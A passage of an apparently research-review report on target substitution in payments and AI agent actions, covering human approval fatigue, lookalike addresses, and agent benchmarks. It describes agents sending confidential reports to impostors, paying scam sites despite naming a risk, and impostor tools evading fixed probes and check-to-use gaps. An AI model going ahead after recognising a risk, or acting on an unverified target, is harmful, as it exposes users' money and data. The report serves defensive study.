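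Evidence from the United Kingdom also indicates that Confirmation of Payee reduces mistaken payments, but its effect on fraud is harder to measure. The trade publication Vixio reported that the Payment Systems Regulator believed the first phase had reduced accidentally misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the regulator, puts consumers' losses to *authorised push payment* scams at £460 million in 2023, three years after Confirmation of Payee name checks launched. In these scams, victims are deceived into authorising the payment. Their monthly value fell by about 21 percent after October 2024, when banks had to start reimbursing most victims. It fell most at firms that previously had the most fraud, so Frontier Economics credits the reimbursement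 rule with at least part of the improvement. The evaluation did not test name checks. The regulator was also extending Confirmation of Payee to many more firms in late 2024, according to the trade site FF News, so name checks may have contributed.

### What a name check cannot catch

Frontier Economics' definition of these scams covers payments that go to someone other than the person the victim meant to pay, and payments that reach the intended person but for a purpose that turns out to be false. A name check can help only with the first kind.

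Suppose Peter Vogel advertises a car that doesn't exist and gives buyers his real name and account number. A buyer who enters both gets a full match. The buyer was deceived about the car but meant to pay Peter Vogel and did, so the approval still meets the condition for soundness.

The check also fails if the payee was wrong from the start. An agent that pays invoices might read the name and account number from the same forged document. The bank would then compare a name and an account that the forger chose, and could report a match. The check only helps if the name comes from somewhere the forger doesn't control, such as the user's own list of suppliers.

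The check also cannot distinguish two people who are both called Anna Keller. If an agent picks the wrong one from the user's contacts, the bank still reports a full match. Nor does the check stop anyone from changing the account number afterward. A separate European rule, discussed below, is meant to prevent that by linking a payment's approval to its amount and payee.

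## Experiments on whether people notice a substituted target

Many of the remedies described so far display the true target, such as a file's canonical path or an account's registered holder. They depend on a person noticing when that target differs from the one they intended. Researchers have measured how well people make such comparisons, mostly with web addresses and cryptographic keys, and more recently with requests from AI agents.

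### Reading web addresses

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, showed 94 American adults about 19 web addresses each and asked which site each one led to. Participants saw only the text of the address, and the instructions warned them that some addresses would be hard to read. The researchers accepted the domain, the name of its owner, or a remark that the address looked fake as a correct answer. By this generous standard, participants got 93 percent of the genuine addresses right and 40 percent of the misleading ones.

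| Kind of address | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 93% |
| Misspelling | 70% |
| Homoglyph | 53% |
| Trusted name with "secure" added | 36% |
| Trusted name to the left of the registrable domain | 31% |
| A long chain of labels to the left of the registrable domain | 26% |

Homoglyphs were among the easier cases. Participants did worst when a correctly spelled, familiar name appeared in a part of the address that doesn't show ownership. Only 16 percent mainly looked for the domain, while 73 percent looked for an organisation they recognised.

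Forty of the 94 participants saw the addresses with the aids that browsers provide, such as darker type for the domain and Punycode for suspicious names. They identified 61 percent of all addresses correctly, compared with 56 percent for the other participants. Participants also overestimated their ability. All but three said they knew how to read a web address.

These participants were trying to identify the site, but people reading ordinary email seldom check a link's address. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a study of how people process suspicious messages, recorded only two occasions when a participant hovered over a link in a phishing email to see its real address. Both participants then reported the email. The paper suggests that people who know how to check an address can interpret it, but two cases is a very small sample, and people who check links may be warier to begin with. Most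 participants saw the real address only in the browser, after clicking, and many of them were still deceived.

### Company names beside the address

To spare users from having to read the address, browsers once displayed a company's name next to it if the site's owner had passed extra checks of its legal identity. Like a bank's name check, this showed who owned the target.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Google hid company names from 1 percent of Chrome users and compared them with another 1 percent who still saw the names. Each group contained millions of browsers, and the main comparison covered two weeks. Most measures of behaviour didn't change, although people who relied on the name should have hesitated when it disappeared, for instance by leaving sooner or submitting fewer forms. The clearest difference was that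 people who could see the name were more likely to open the panel behind it.

This experiment used genuine sites, so it didn't measure fraud directly. But a perfect copy of a company's site without the company's certificate would look just like these pages to a visitor. Thompson and colleagues also surveyed more than 1,000 people about new ways of displaying addresses that were meant to draw attention to the domain, but none had a significant effect.

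The company name was also often unfamiliar, because a site's brand can differ from the legal name of the firm behind it. It could be misleading too, as researchers had shown by obtaining certificates with deceptive names. Safari had stopped showing the name by the time of the study, and the Brave browser had chosen not to show it. Google had announced in 2018 that Chrome would move towards removing the marks that tell users a page is secure.

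Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user, such as full-page ones, over marks of approval. A mark of approval protects people only if they notice when it is missing. An agent's dialog would have the same problem if it put a badge next to known payees and nothing next to new ones. A sentence saying that the user has never paid this account would at least give them something to notice.

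### Comparing key fingerprints

People who exchange encrypted messages can check for impersonators by comparing *key fingerprints*, which are codes, usually derived from a hash, that identify cryptographic keys. An approver does the same task when checking the hash in a dialog against one from a trusted source.

*Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (Blanchard, Selker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which Dechand and colleagues asked 1,047 people to compare fingerprints in several formats. Participants compared a code on a business card with one on a phone. The false codes matched the real ones at the beginning, at the end and in part of the middle, much like the lookalike addresses in address poisoning.

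| Format | False codes accepted | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters a to f) | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Unrelated words, from two different lists | 5.8% and 8.8% | 8.7 and 13.0 seconds |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

People took about a second longer with sentences than with hexadecimal codes, but made less than a third as many errors. They were also faster and more accurate with one word list than with the other.

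*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) tested eight fingerprint formats on 661 people. One was a drawing of a unicorn whose features depended on the key. Against the strongest simulated attacks, accuracy was about 94 percent for sentences and 46 percent for unicorns, according to Blanchard and colleagues. A picture is quick to take in, but an attacker who can generate many keys may find one whose picture is similar enough to be mistaken for the original.

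A longer hash protects software better because it is harder to forge in full, but it gives an attacker more room to hide a difference from a human reader. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), people accepted 13 percent of highly similar false codes at the shortest length tested and 44 percent at three times that length.

To find a better way to present the two codes, Blanchard and colleagues asked 178 volunteers to compare strings shown either side by side or overlaid in different colours. With 15 random characters, the average error rate was 12 percent for side-by-side strings and 6.5 percent for overlaid ones, and overlaying more than halved the time. The two averages come from somewhat different mixes of questions, and software faults lost some of the data, but the error rate was still several percent with overlaid strings. A SHA-256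 hash in hexadecimal has 64 characters, more than four times as many as these strings.

All these participants knew they were looking for differences. In a trial run, Dechand and colleagues found that people detected far more attacks when attacks were frequent, so real users, who rarely or never meet one, would probably do worse. Real users may not compare the codes at all. *The Effect of Length* cites an inquiry at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users, where staff could not recall anyone ever checking a server's key fingerprint through a separate channel.

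An approval dialog should therefore not ask a person to compare hashes, since the software can check a pinned hash itself and report the result. If a person has to carry a code between two devices that don't trust each other, sentences are the best of the tested formats.

### Repeated prompts

*Habituation*, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, is one cause of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of this effect in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an assistant. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after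 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with habituation, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic used the study to support a product change that replaced most prompts with checks by a model. The testers were not risking their own files, and people might take more care on their own computers. But the command was visibly dangerous, and a lookalike target would give the reader fewer signs of a problem.

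People also miss deceptions outside permission prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use agents that the researchers had compromised for tasks such as choosing a job candidate. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work to avoid putting people on guard. Only 8.6 percent noticed a problem, and 2.7 percent correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

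In a smaller experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. Participants readily found faults that made a visible check fail, but they often missed faults that didn't, while remaining confident in their judgement. A call that reaches the wrong object usually causes no visible failure, because the call is valid and the software reports success.

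### What acceptance rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 percent. People often take both figures as evidence that users no longer look at what they approve.

They can't establish that alone. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, $g$ the share of good requests the user approves, and $b$ the share of bad requests the user approves. The acceptance rate is

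$$A = (1 - p)\,g + p\,b.$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is bad. A perfect reviewer, with $g = 1$ and $b = 0$, would approve 99.9 percent of prompts, and someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100 percent. The reported 97 percent is lower than both, so most of the refusals must have had other causes, such as a user changing their mind about a harmless command. Safety depends on $b$, which hardly affects $A$ when bad prompts are rare.

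The rate also depends on which prompts remain. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. A rise from 93 to 97 percent could reflect better agents or a different mix of users as easily as growing carelessness.

Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

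Quick approval can be reasonable when an action is easy to undo. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch agents depends on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and practical limits such as time and fatigue. The blind test is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97 percent, because it measured what people did with a request they should have refused.

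### The case for better displays

The best evidence that a fuller dialog helps comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026), a study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. Each person used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated restrictions. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Others depended on earlier steps, such as building an attachment from data that the user had said must not leave.

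| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restrictions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

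The exact details helped, and adding the user's own restrictions and the history helped further. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

Browser aids had a weak effect, but they changed only the appearance of an address that was already on the screen. Hossain and colleagues supplied facts that the short prompt had left out, including the instruction against which to judge the request. Prompts in real use often lack such facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found 31 in which the prompt didn't give users enough information, typically because it showed a command but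 not how it would affect their files.

Still, people using the best display approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The conditions favoured them, since half the relevant requests were traps and the session lasted about 20 minutes. Even when the violation was visible in the request itself, they approved 7 of 40.

### The case for fewer prompts

If attention runs out, asking less often might protect people better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers every action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than one that refers only some. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a reviewer catches 5 percent of dangerous requests when asked about everything and 17 percent when still fresh. If a filter refers a share $s$ of the dangerous requests to the fresh reviewer and lets the rest run, the reviewer catches more in total when

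$$0.17\,s > 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.29.$$

The filter would only have to recognise about three in ten dangerous requests. But even with a perfect filter, the reviewer would approve 83 percent of dangerous requests, so fewer prompts are not much of a defence unless the reviewer also checks each one more carefully.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no improvement from standing permission rules in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action approved 40 percent of those seven. Others first set rules to allow, refuse or ask about each category of action. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the excessive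 actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower with rules than with asking every time.

Most people had chosen "ask" for most categories, so the rules seldom decided a request in advance. The session averaged about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue, so it doesn't show how people respond after hundreds of prompts. Some participants may have approved actions because they liked the idea, not because they misread the prompts, which described each action accurately. Those asked every time were evidently telling the requests apart, since 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight and 21 percent approved a public post about the trip.

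The warnings that worked in Li and colleagues' study interrupted the person's task and were easy to verify, which suggests that prompts should have both features. Other warnings often made people trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness.

### The case for leaving comparison to software

The experiments on addresses and fingerprints favour a third approach, in which people never have to judge whether two names are the same. Readers missed a few percent of the false codes in the best format, and most of the misleading web addresses, while an exact comparison by software misses none.

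This evidence is the strongest of the three, but it covers only part of the problem. Software can detect that an account differs from the one the user paid in May, but not whether the supplier has changed banks. Somebody who knows what the user intended has to decide about each new target, and the study by Hossain and colleagues suggests which facts would help. The approaches are therefore compatible. Software can compare names and show a prompt only when the target is new or different. Whether another model could make that decision is covered below, with tests of approval designs.

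### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how often people approve an agent's action when a lookalike has replaced the target. Hossain and colleagues included prohibited recipients but didn't report results for those that resembled permitted ones. Anthropic substituted a dangerous command rather than a lookalike target. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested approval dialogs against decoy recipients, but they used language models and simulated people as approvers and make no claim about how often real people catch attacks.

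In their disclosures about symbolic links, Wiz and Adversa also did not test how many developers would have refused if the dialog had shown the true destination. A long path to an unfamiliar configuration file may mean little to someone in the middle of a task.

Researchers could answer this by using Anthropic's blind design with a different substitution. Testers would work through a long session of ordinary requests, in which one prompt would show the true path, domain or payee of a wrong target. Randomly varying the display and when that prompt appears would separate the effect of the display from that of fatigue. The researchers would also have to count refusals of legitimate requests, since a dialog that frightened people into refusing everything would otherwise appear to work perfectly.

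## Experiments on whether AI agents pick and keep the right target

An agent chooses its target before the approval prompt appears, and the person reading the prompt may not notice if the target is wrong. Several research groups have tested how well agents choose targets and whether the target is still the same when they act on it.

### Right tool, wrong target

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Each task came with the correct tool, and most came with records that were easy to confuse, such as two people with the same first name. They ran the tasks on five models with six methods, for 1,800 runs. The models never chose a wrong tool, but with the four methods that made them act immediately, they acted on a wrong target in 24 to 26 percent of runs.

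This error rate is the share of runs with an entity binding failure, in which the model uses the correct tool on the wrong target. It also includes runs in which the model acts on a request that fits several records equally well.

Most errors came from a few kinds of task. The table gives results for the simplest method, in which the model receives the request, records and tools, and then acts. The task counts were calculated from the published percentages.

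| Kind of task | Tasks | Wrong-target rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requests, and requests involving similar documents, accounts or records | 34 | 0% |
| Shared names, or one name used in several systems | 13 | 20% |
| Calendar events that depend on timing | 8 | 100% |
| Requests that fit several records equally well | 5 | 100% |

The last two rows account for 65 of this method's 78 errors. A model that has to act can't get the last five tasks right. The eight calendar tasks are harder to interpret. Models often rescheduled an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch event. When five models fail every time, the task may be hard, or its answer key may depend on a reading of the request that few people would share.

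### Asking instead of guessing

The other two methods put a check, or gate, between the model's choice and the action. In principle, the gate scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. Let $s_1$ be the best score and $s_2$ the second best. The call goes ahead only if

$$s_1 > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s_1 - s_2 > \lambda,$$

where $\tau$ is the minimum score and $\lambda$ the minimum lead. Suppose the Alex in finance scores 0.85 and the Alex in sales 0.80, with $\tau = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The best score is high enough, but the lead is only 0.05, so the agent asks which Alex the user means. Babu and Indukuri approximated this rule with written instructions to the model, not with calibrated scores. The stricter of the two methods also made the model record evidence for its choice.

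Both gates eliminated actions on wrong targets, but by acting much less often. In 300 runs, the simplest direct method acted on the right target 222 times and on a wrong one 78 times. The plain gate acted correctly 95 times and deferred the other 205. It therefore avoided 78 wrong actions but gave up 127 right ones, or about 1.6 for each error avoided. The stricter gate gave up 144 right actions.

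Babu and Indukuri report that the gates never asked for clarification unnecessarily, but their measure covers only tasks they had labelled unambiguous. The direct method was correct in all 170 runs of the 34 tasks in the table's first row. The gate completed only 95 runs in total, so it deferred at least 75 that the direct method would have got right. That many deferrals may be acceptable before deleting a customer's record but not before opening a document.

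One of the direct methods retrieved the matching records for the model to choose from, but its error rate was still 26 percent. The study didn't test an ordinary assistant that could ask a question at any point, so the 26 percent applies to models that had to guess.

### Lookalike senders

Nobody was trying to deceive the agent in these tasks, but an attacker can deliberately send a confusable message to an email inbox. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested this on agents that work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. In one group of eight tasks, the user asks the agent to reply to a named colleague and attach a confidential sales report. The inbox holds a genuine message from the colleague and another from an impostor with a similar address. In half of these tasks, the agent has to scroll to find the genuine message.

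The researchers also gave ten tasks they considered hard, drawn from several of their test sets, to two recent Claude models with the provider's normal safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two tasks, both times sending the report to an impostor that resembled the real sender. Ten tasks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, since a model that failed 26 percent of such tasks would still pass all ten about one time in twenty.

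In a larger test, Seip and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with their own design, SA-CUA, on 78 tasks. In each task, the attacker replaces a value the agent needs, such as a recipient, an attachment or a download link.

| Model | Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary | 43.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary | 38.5% | 60.3% |
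| GPT-5.6 Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 69.2% |

The Qwen figures count an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna had only one run. Only 28 of the 78 tasks involved email, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fall for lookalike senders.

### Looking up the contact

SA-CUA divides the work between two models. One plans and acts from screenshots in which the software has blacked out anything a stranger could have written. The other can read the hidden parts but can't act. Earlier designs protected the planner by letting the second model return only values of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address. This keeps out written instructions but not lookalike email addresses, because they are also valid addresses.

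SA-CUA therefore requires an independent check before the planner can use such a value. To find a colleague's message, the planner looks up the colleague in a contact book that the user set up beforehand and gets an exact address. It then asks the surrounding software to reveal the inbox rows from that address. If $c$ is the address in the contact book and $a(r)$ the sender's address in row $r$, the software uncovers the row only when

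$$a(r) = c.$$

The comparison doesn't use the displayed name. The impostor's row stays black, and the software blocks clicks on blacked-out areas. An attacker can't influence $c$, because it comes from a source the attacker can't write to. A bank's name check also requires a source the attacker can't write to.

Like a contact book, the lookup can't help with a correspondent who isn't listed, and it would accept a message from a colleague's real account that an attacker had taken over. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks on trusted sources from their study. They reveal only the sender of a matching message, because knowing who sent it doesn't make its contents safe to follow.

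With the full design, completion of ordinary tasks with no attacker fell from 58 percent to between 31 and 39 percent on one test set, and from about 91 to about 50 percent on another. Some of those tasks depended on information the agent could not verify. The software also hid 62 to 77 percent of the trustworthy screen items. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times with caching. Most of the lost completions and extra tokens probably come from masking the screen and from the long instructions the planner needs. An agent that sends email through a direct tool call could compare the recipient with the contact book without masking or long instructions.

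### Disguised web addresses

In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accept disguised web addresses. They took the domains of known malicious websites and changed the parts of the address that a domain's owner can choose freely, which are the labels before the domain and the path and parameters after it. This produced 61,845 addresses for ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel. Across 12 models, the average acceptance rate ranged from 32.9 to 99.9 percent.

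The lower figure, 32.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, is inflated. Whenever a model accepted fewer than 10 percent of the addresses in a situation, another model rewrote the disguises for up to ten rounds to make them more convincing. Before this rewriting, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted about 14 percent of the addresses on average.

That result also shows that the score has little to do with ability, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was the oldest OpenAI model in the test and the later GPT-4o mini accepted about 90 percent of the malicious addresses. The score covers only malicious addresses, so a model that rejected every link would appear perfectly safe. URLGuard, a small model that Kong and colleagues trained as a filter, reduced acceptance by 81 percentage points on average, but the score doesn't show how many legitimate addresses it would block.

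Most of the models are now old, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues also scored the models' written answers about an address, not their actions. The agent received a message recommending a link, often as "official" or "trusted", and had to judge the risk. It had no approved address to compare with the link, so the test measures gullibility more than the ability to notice a substitution. In a separate check, an agent did open three of the real malicious sites.

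Within the benchmark, attacks succeeded 71.5 percent of the time when the address contained reassuring phrases, compared with 60.9 percent when it contained a well-known site's domain in the wrong place. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because models have learned what well-known sites' addresses normally look like. People are also poor at spotting a trusted name in the wrong part of an address, though the experiments on people were designed to answer a different question.

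A better test would put the genuine address next to the false one. Seip and colleagues did something close to this in 40 of their 78 tasks, where a forum thread contained both a genuine download link and a malicious one. But fake replies supported the malicious link, so those tasks also measure how persuasive the replies were.

### Current models on fraudulent websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites so that agents could use them safely, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Six current models, most of them lighter versions such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, received ordinary requests and could click, type and pay with simulated money. On the scam sites, they completed the fraudulent transaction or handed over the requested information in 11 to 35 percent of runs. On the legitimate sites, they completed 94 to 100 percent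 of tasks.

Many of these scams, such as fake investment schemes run under their own names, aren't identity substitutions. The closest category, sites that impersonate a brand or an authority, deceived the models in 10 to 23 percent of runs.

The web address had little effect on the models' decisions. When Wu and colleagues hid it, the rate at which models were deceived rose by only two percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Only 3.2 percent of the models' warnings to users cited the address alone. In another 100 runs, two of the models could consult other websites, but neither did. The models were evidently judging pages by their content. A faithful copy of a real payment page would give them little to notice, but the benchmark can't test this because every scam site in it was designed to show a visible warning sign.

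Recognising a scam was also not enough to stop the models from going ahead. When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, they identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them earlier. In 220 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded, the model mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Models that went ahead despite mentioning a risk often cited the user's request as their reason, treating it as permission for whatever terms the site imposed. The models paid in 22 percent of runs even when a site asked for payment to a private individual.

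A one-sentence warning that some sites might be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points among the three models tested with it. It also lowered completion on legitimate sites by three points.

### Changes between two tool calls

A correct choice can still go wrong if the target changes before the agent acts. Lilienthal and Hong describe their 2025 paper as the first study of this gap between check and use in agents. They tested three defences on a set of 66 tasks called TOCTOU-Bench.

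The first defence rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the original requests were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan.

The second defence is a monitor that stops the agent when it is about to complete a flagged pair of tool calls. GPT-4o reviewed every ordered pair of tools and flagged those in which the first call might check something that the second relies on. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14 percent of those the agent produced. It used only the tools' descriptions, and whether a gap between two calls matters often depends on the request.

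The third defence, combining two calls into one, shortened the gap to under a tenth of a second. But the model no longer reads the first result before the second call, so combining works for "find this file and send it" but not when the model has to judge what it found.

Together, the defences reduced the share of runs containing the fault from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong counted runs that left a gap open. They did not have an attacker change anything during it, so neither figure measures how often attacks succeed.

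### Changes on a web page

Jiang and colleagues changed the target while the agent was working. They tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. Each page changed after the agent looked at it and before it acted.

| What changed | Pages | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: something moved or covered the target | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data: a price, bid or stock level changed | 7 | 10 of 10 |
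| Validity: a login code or test expired | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood the layout changes select a button or link by its identity in the page's code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so they click whatever has moved there. An agent that refers to the element itself either reaches the right one or fails because that element has disappeared. A file handle has the same advantage over a path.

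Identifying the right element doesn't help if what it does has changed by the time the agent acts. In one test, the user wants a ticket only if it costs no more than $600. The price rises to $700 while the agent is thinking, and the agent still presses the button. This counts as a substitution if the user approved a ticket at a stated price.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two defences on one of the agents. One was telling it to be careful about page updates, which made no difference. The warning in ScamWorld worked because the evidence was already on the page and the model only had to act on it, but here the page changes after the model has looked at it.

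The second defence checks the page just before the agent acts. While the model is deciding, the browser records any additions, removals, text changes and changes in the size of visible elements. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user. This prevented every failure in ten runs on each of the 14 pages. It reduced the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

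The software cancels the action after almost any change it records, even one that doesn't affect the target, so the check is stricter than the definition of the fault requires. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a rotating advertisement can cause unnecessary pauses. They report how many failures the check prevented and how much time it added, but not how often it would interrupt ordinary browsing. Frequent alerts could cause the same approval fatigue as frequent prompts.

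One proposal is for browsers to let an agent submit an action together with a condition, such as the target's identity and position. The browser would act only if the condition still held, which would close the remaining gap between checking the target and acting on it, while ignoring changes that don't affect the condition.

### Tools with copied descriptions

Agents often choose tools by their descriptions, which anyone can copy. The operator of a remote tool can also change how it behaves without changing its description, and a content hash can't reveal this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found 5.5 percent affected by tool poisoning, in which a description contains malicious instructions, though a copied description may contain nothing suspicious.

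*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a tool by its answers. When a user first accepts a tool, the software sends it a set of test inputs, called probes, and records the answers. Before a later use, the software secretly picks some of these probes at random and sends them to every candidate tool. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1. It selects the candidate with the smallest average difference. If that difference is still too large, or two candidates are nearly tied, it selects none.

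In a test using stored answers from real tools, methods had to pick each genuine tool from a group that included up to eight impostors with copied descriptions. With eight impostors, methods that chose by description were right about 11 percent of the time, no better than picking at random from nine tools. ProbeID was right in 95.6 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the impostor's altered answers looked the same as the genuine tool's on every probe. Simpler methods that only checked whether answers matched exactly did equally well.

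### How many probes are needed

Let $M$ be the number of candidates and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. The *margin* $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in true average distance between a wrong tool and the right one. The right tool wins if every candidate's measured average is within $\gamma/2$ of its true value. For $m$ independent probes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one candidate misses by more than this to $2e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. Adding this up over $M$ candidates and requiring the total to be less than $\delta$ gives

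$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

For a margin of 0.5, ten candidates and a 5 percent chance of error, the right-hand side is $8 \ln 400 \approx 47.9$, so 48 probes are enough. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Margin | Candidates | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,199 |

An attacker gains little by adding more copies, but a lot by making each copy behave almost like the original. The software also has to send every probe to every candidate, so 48 probes and ten candidates require 480 calls.

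The formula assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates. If an impostor has replaced it, the software has only one tool to test and must decide whether that tool's answers are close enough to the record. With an error of 5 percent, Chen and colleagues derive a tolerance of $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 2m}$ for $m$ probes, or about 0.06 for 512 probes. A tool that gives a wrong answer to one input in twenty differs by at most 0.05 on average, so it can pass. In their tests, replacements of this kind passed for 14 of 22 tools. Sharper statistical tests, which they added after seeing these results, did better.

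### Fewer wrong answers in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID inside an agent, using 16 tasks from an existing benchmark. They replaced some tools with versions that returned altered answers. They then repeated each of the agent's calls on the genuine tool and compared the results to find every altered value.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned altered answers | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
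| Calls refused | None | 102 |
| Tasks affected | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

ProbeID removed most of the wrong answers, but more than half the tasks still contained at least one, which is enough to affect a task. It refused nothing when no tools had been replaced. The benchmark's measure of success gave a perfect score in every condition, including those with altered answers, so an agent can appear to finish its work correctly while relying on false data throughout.

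All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One works on data the agent created earlier, but the probes referred to data that didn't exist. The other accepts so few kinds of input that only seven different probes were possible, and none revealed the change. More probes from the same set would not have helped.

### Changes in real tools

Chen and colleagues repeated the same probes on 59 tools from 16 public MCP servers over 11 weeks to see how often genuine tools change. Although they had pinned each server to an exact version, seven tools changed their answers by more than normal variation could explain. Three of them report the weather and had received legitimate updates. A fourth recommends documentation pages, and its answers drifted until they had nothing in common with the recorded ones. The other three changed after a reinstallation. Their own version numbers stayed the same,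 but they accepted a range of versions of a component they depended on, and the newly installed version worded its error messages differently.

None of these changes was shown to be malicious. They confirm that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number is pinned, if the tool fetches live data or unpinned components. They would also have inconvenienced users, since ProbeID has to refuse a legitimately changed tool until someone records new answers.

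### Changes that recorded answers can't reveal

ProbeID can't detect a change that affects only inputs outside its probes. It also misses side effects, so a tool could return every expected answer while sending the user's messages to a stranger. If the tool was already malicious when the software recorded its answers, ProbeID will treat the malicious behaviour as correct.

Keeping the probes secret also matters. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed set of probes could not detect an impostor that behaved correctly on exactly those inputs. Choosing probes at random makes this evasion harder, but in the agent experiment the software used its whole set of up to 512 probes at every check. They note that the experiment does not cover attackers who watch the probes and adapt.

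Probing a tool also means running it, so Chen and colleagues limit probes to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox. Testing a payment tool this way would mean making 48 payments. The method is therefore hardest to apply to the tools with the most dangerous effects, unless the operator provides a test version. Even then, the test version may not behave like the real one.

### How the test sets shape the results

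Most of these researchers wrote their own tasks, which can make a rule look better than it is. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), for example, studied agents that screen email for fraud. In 98.4 percent of its legitimate emails, the links lead to the sender's domain, so a rule that distrusts any mismatch raises almost no false alarms. When the researchers added ordinary emails with links to other domains, false alarms rose sharply. Unlike a contact lookup, this rule compares two things that the attacker controls, and the study also included 73 fraudulent emails in which the attacker used the same domain for both the address and the link.

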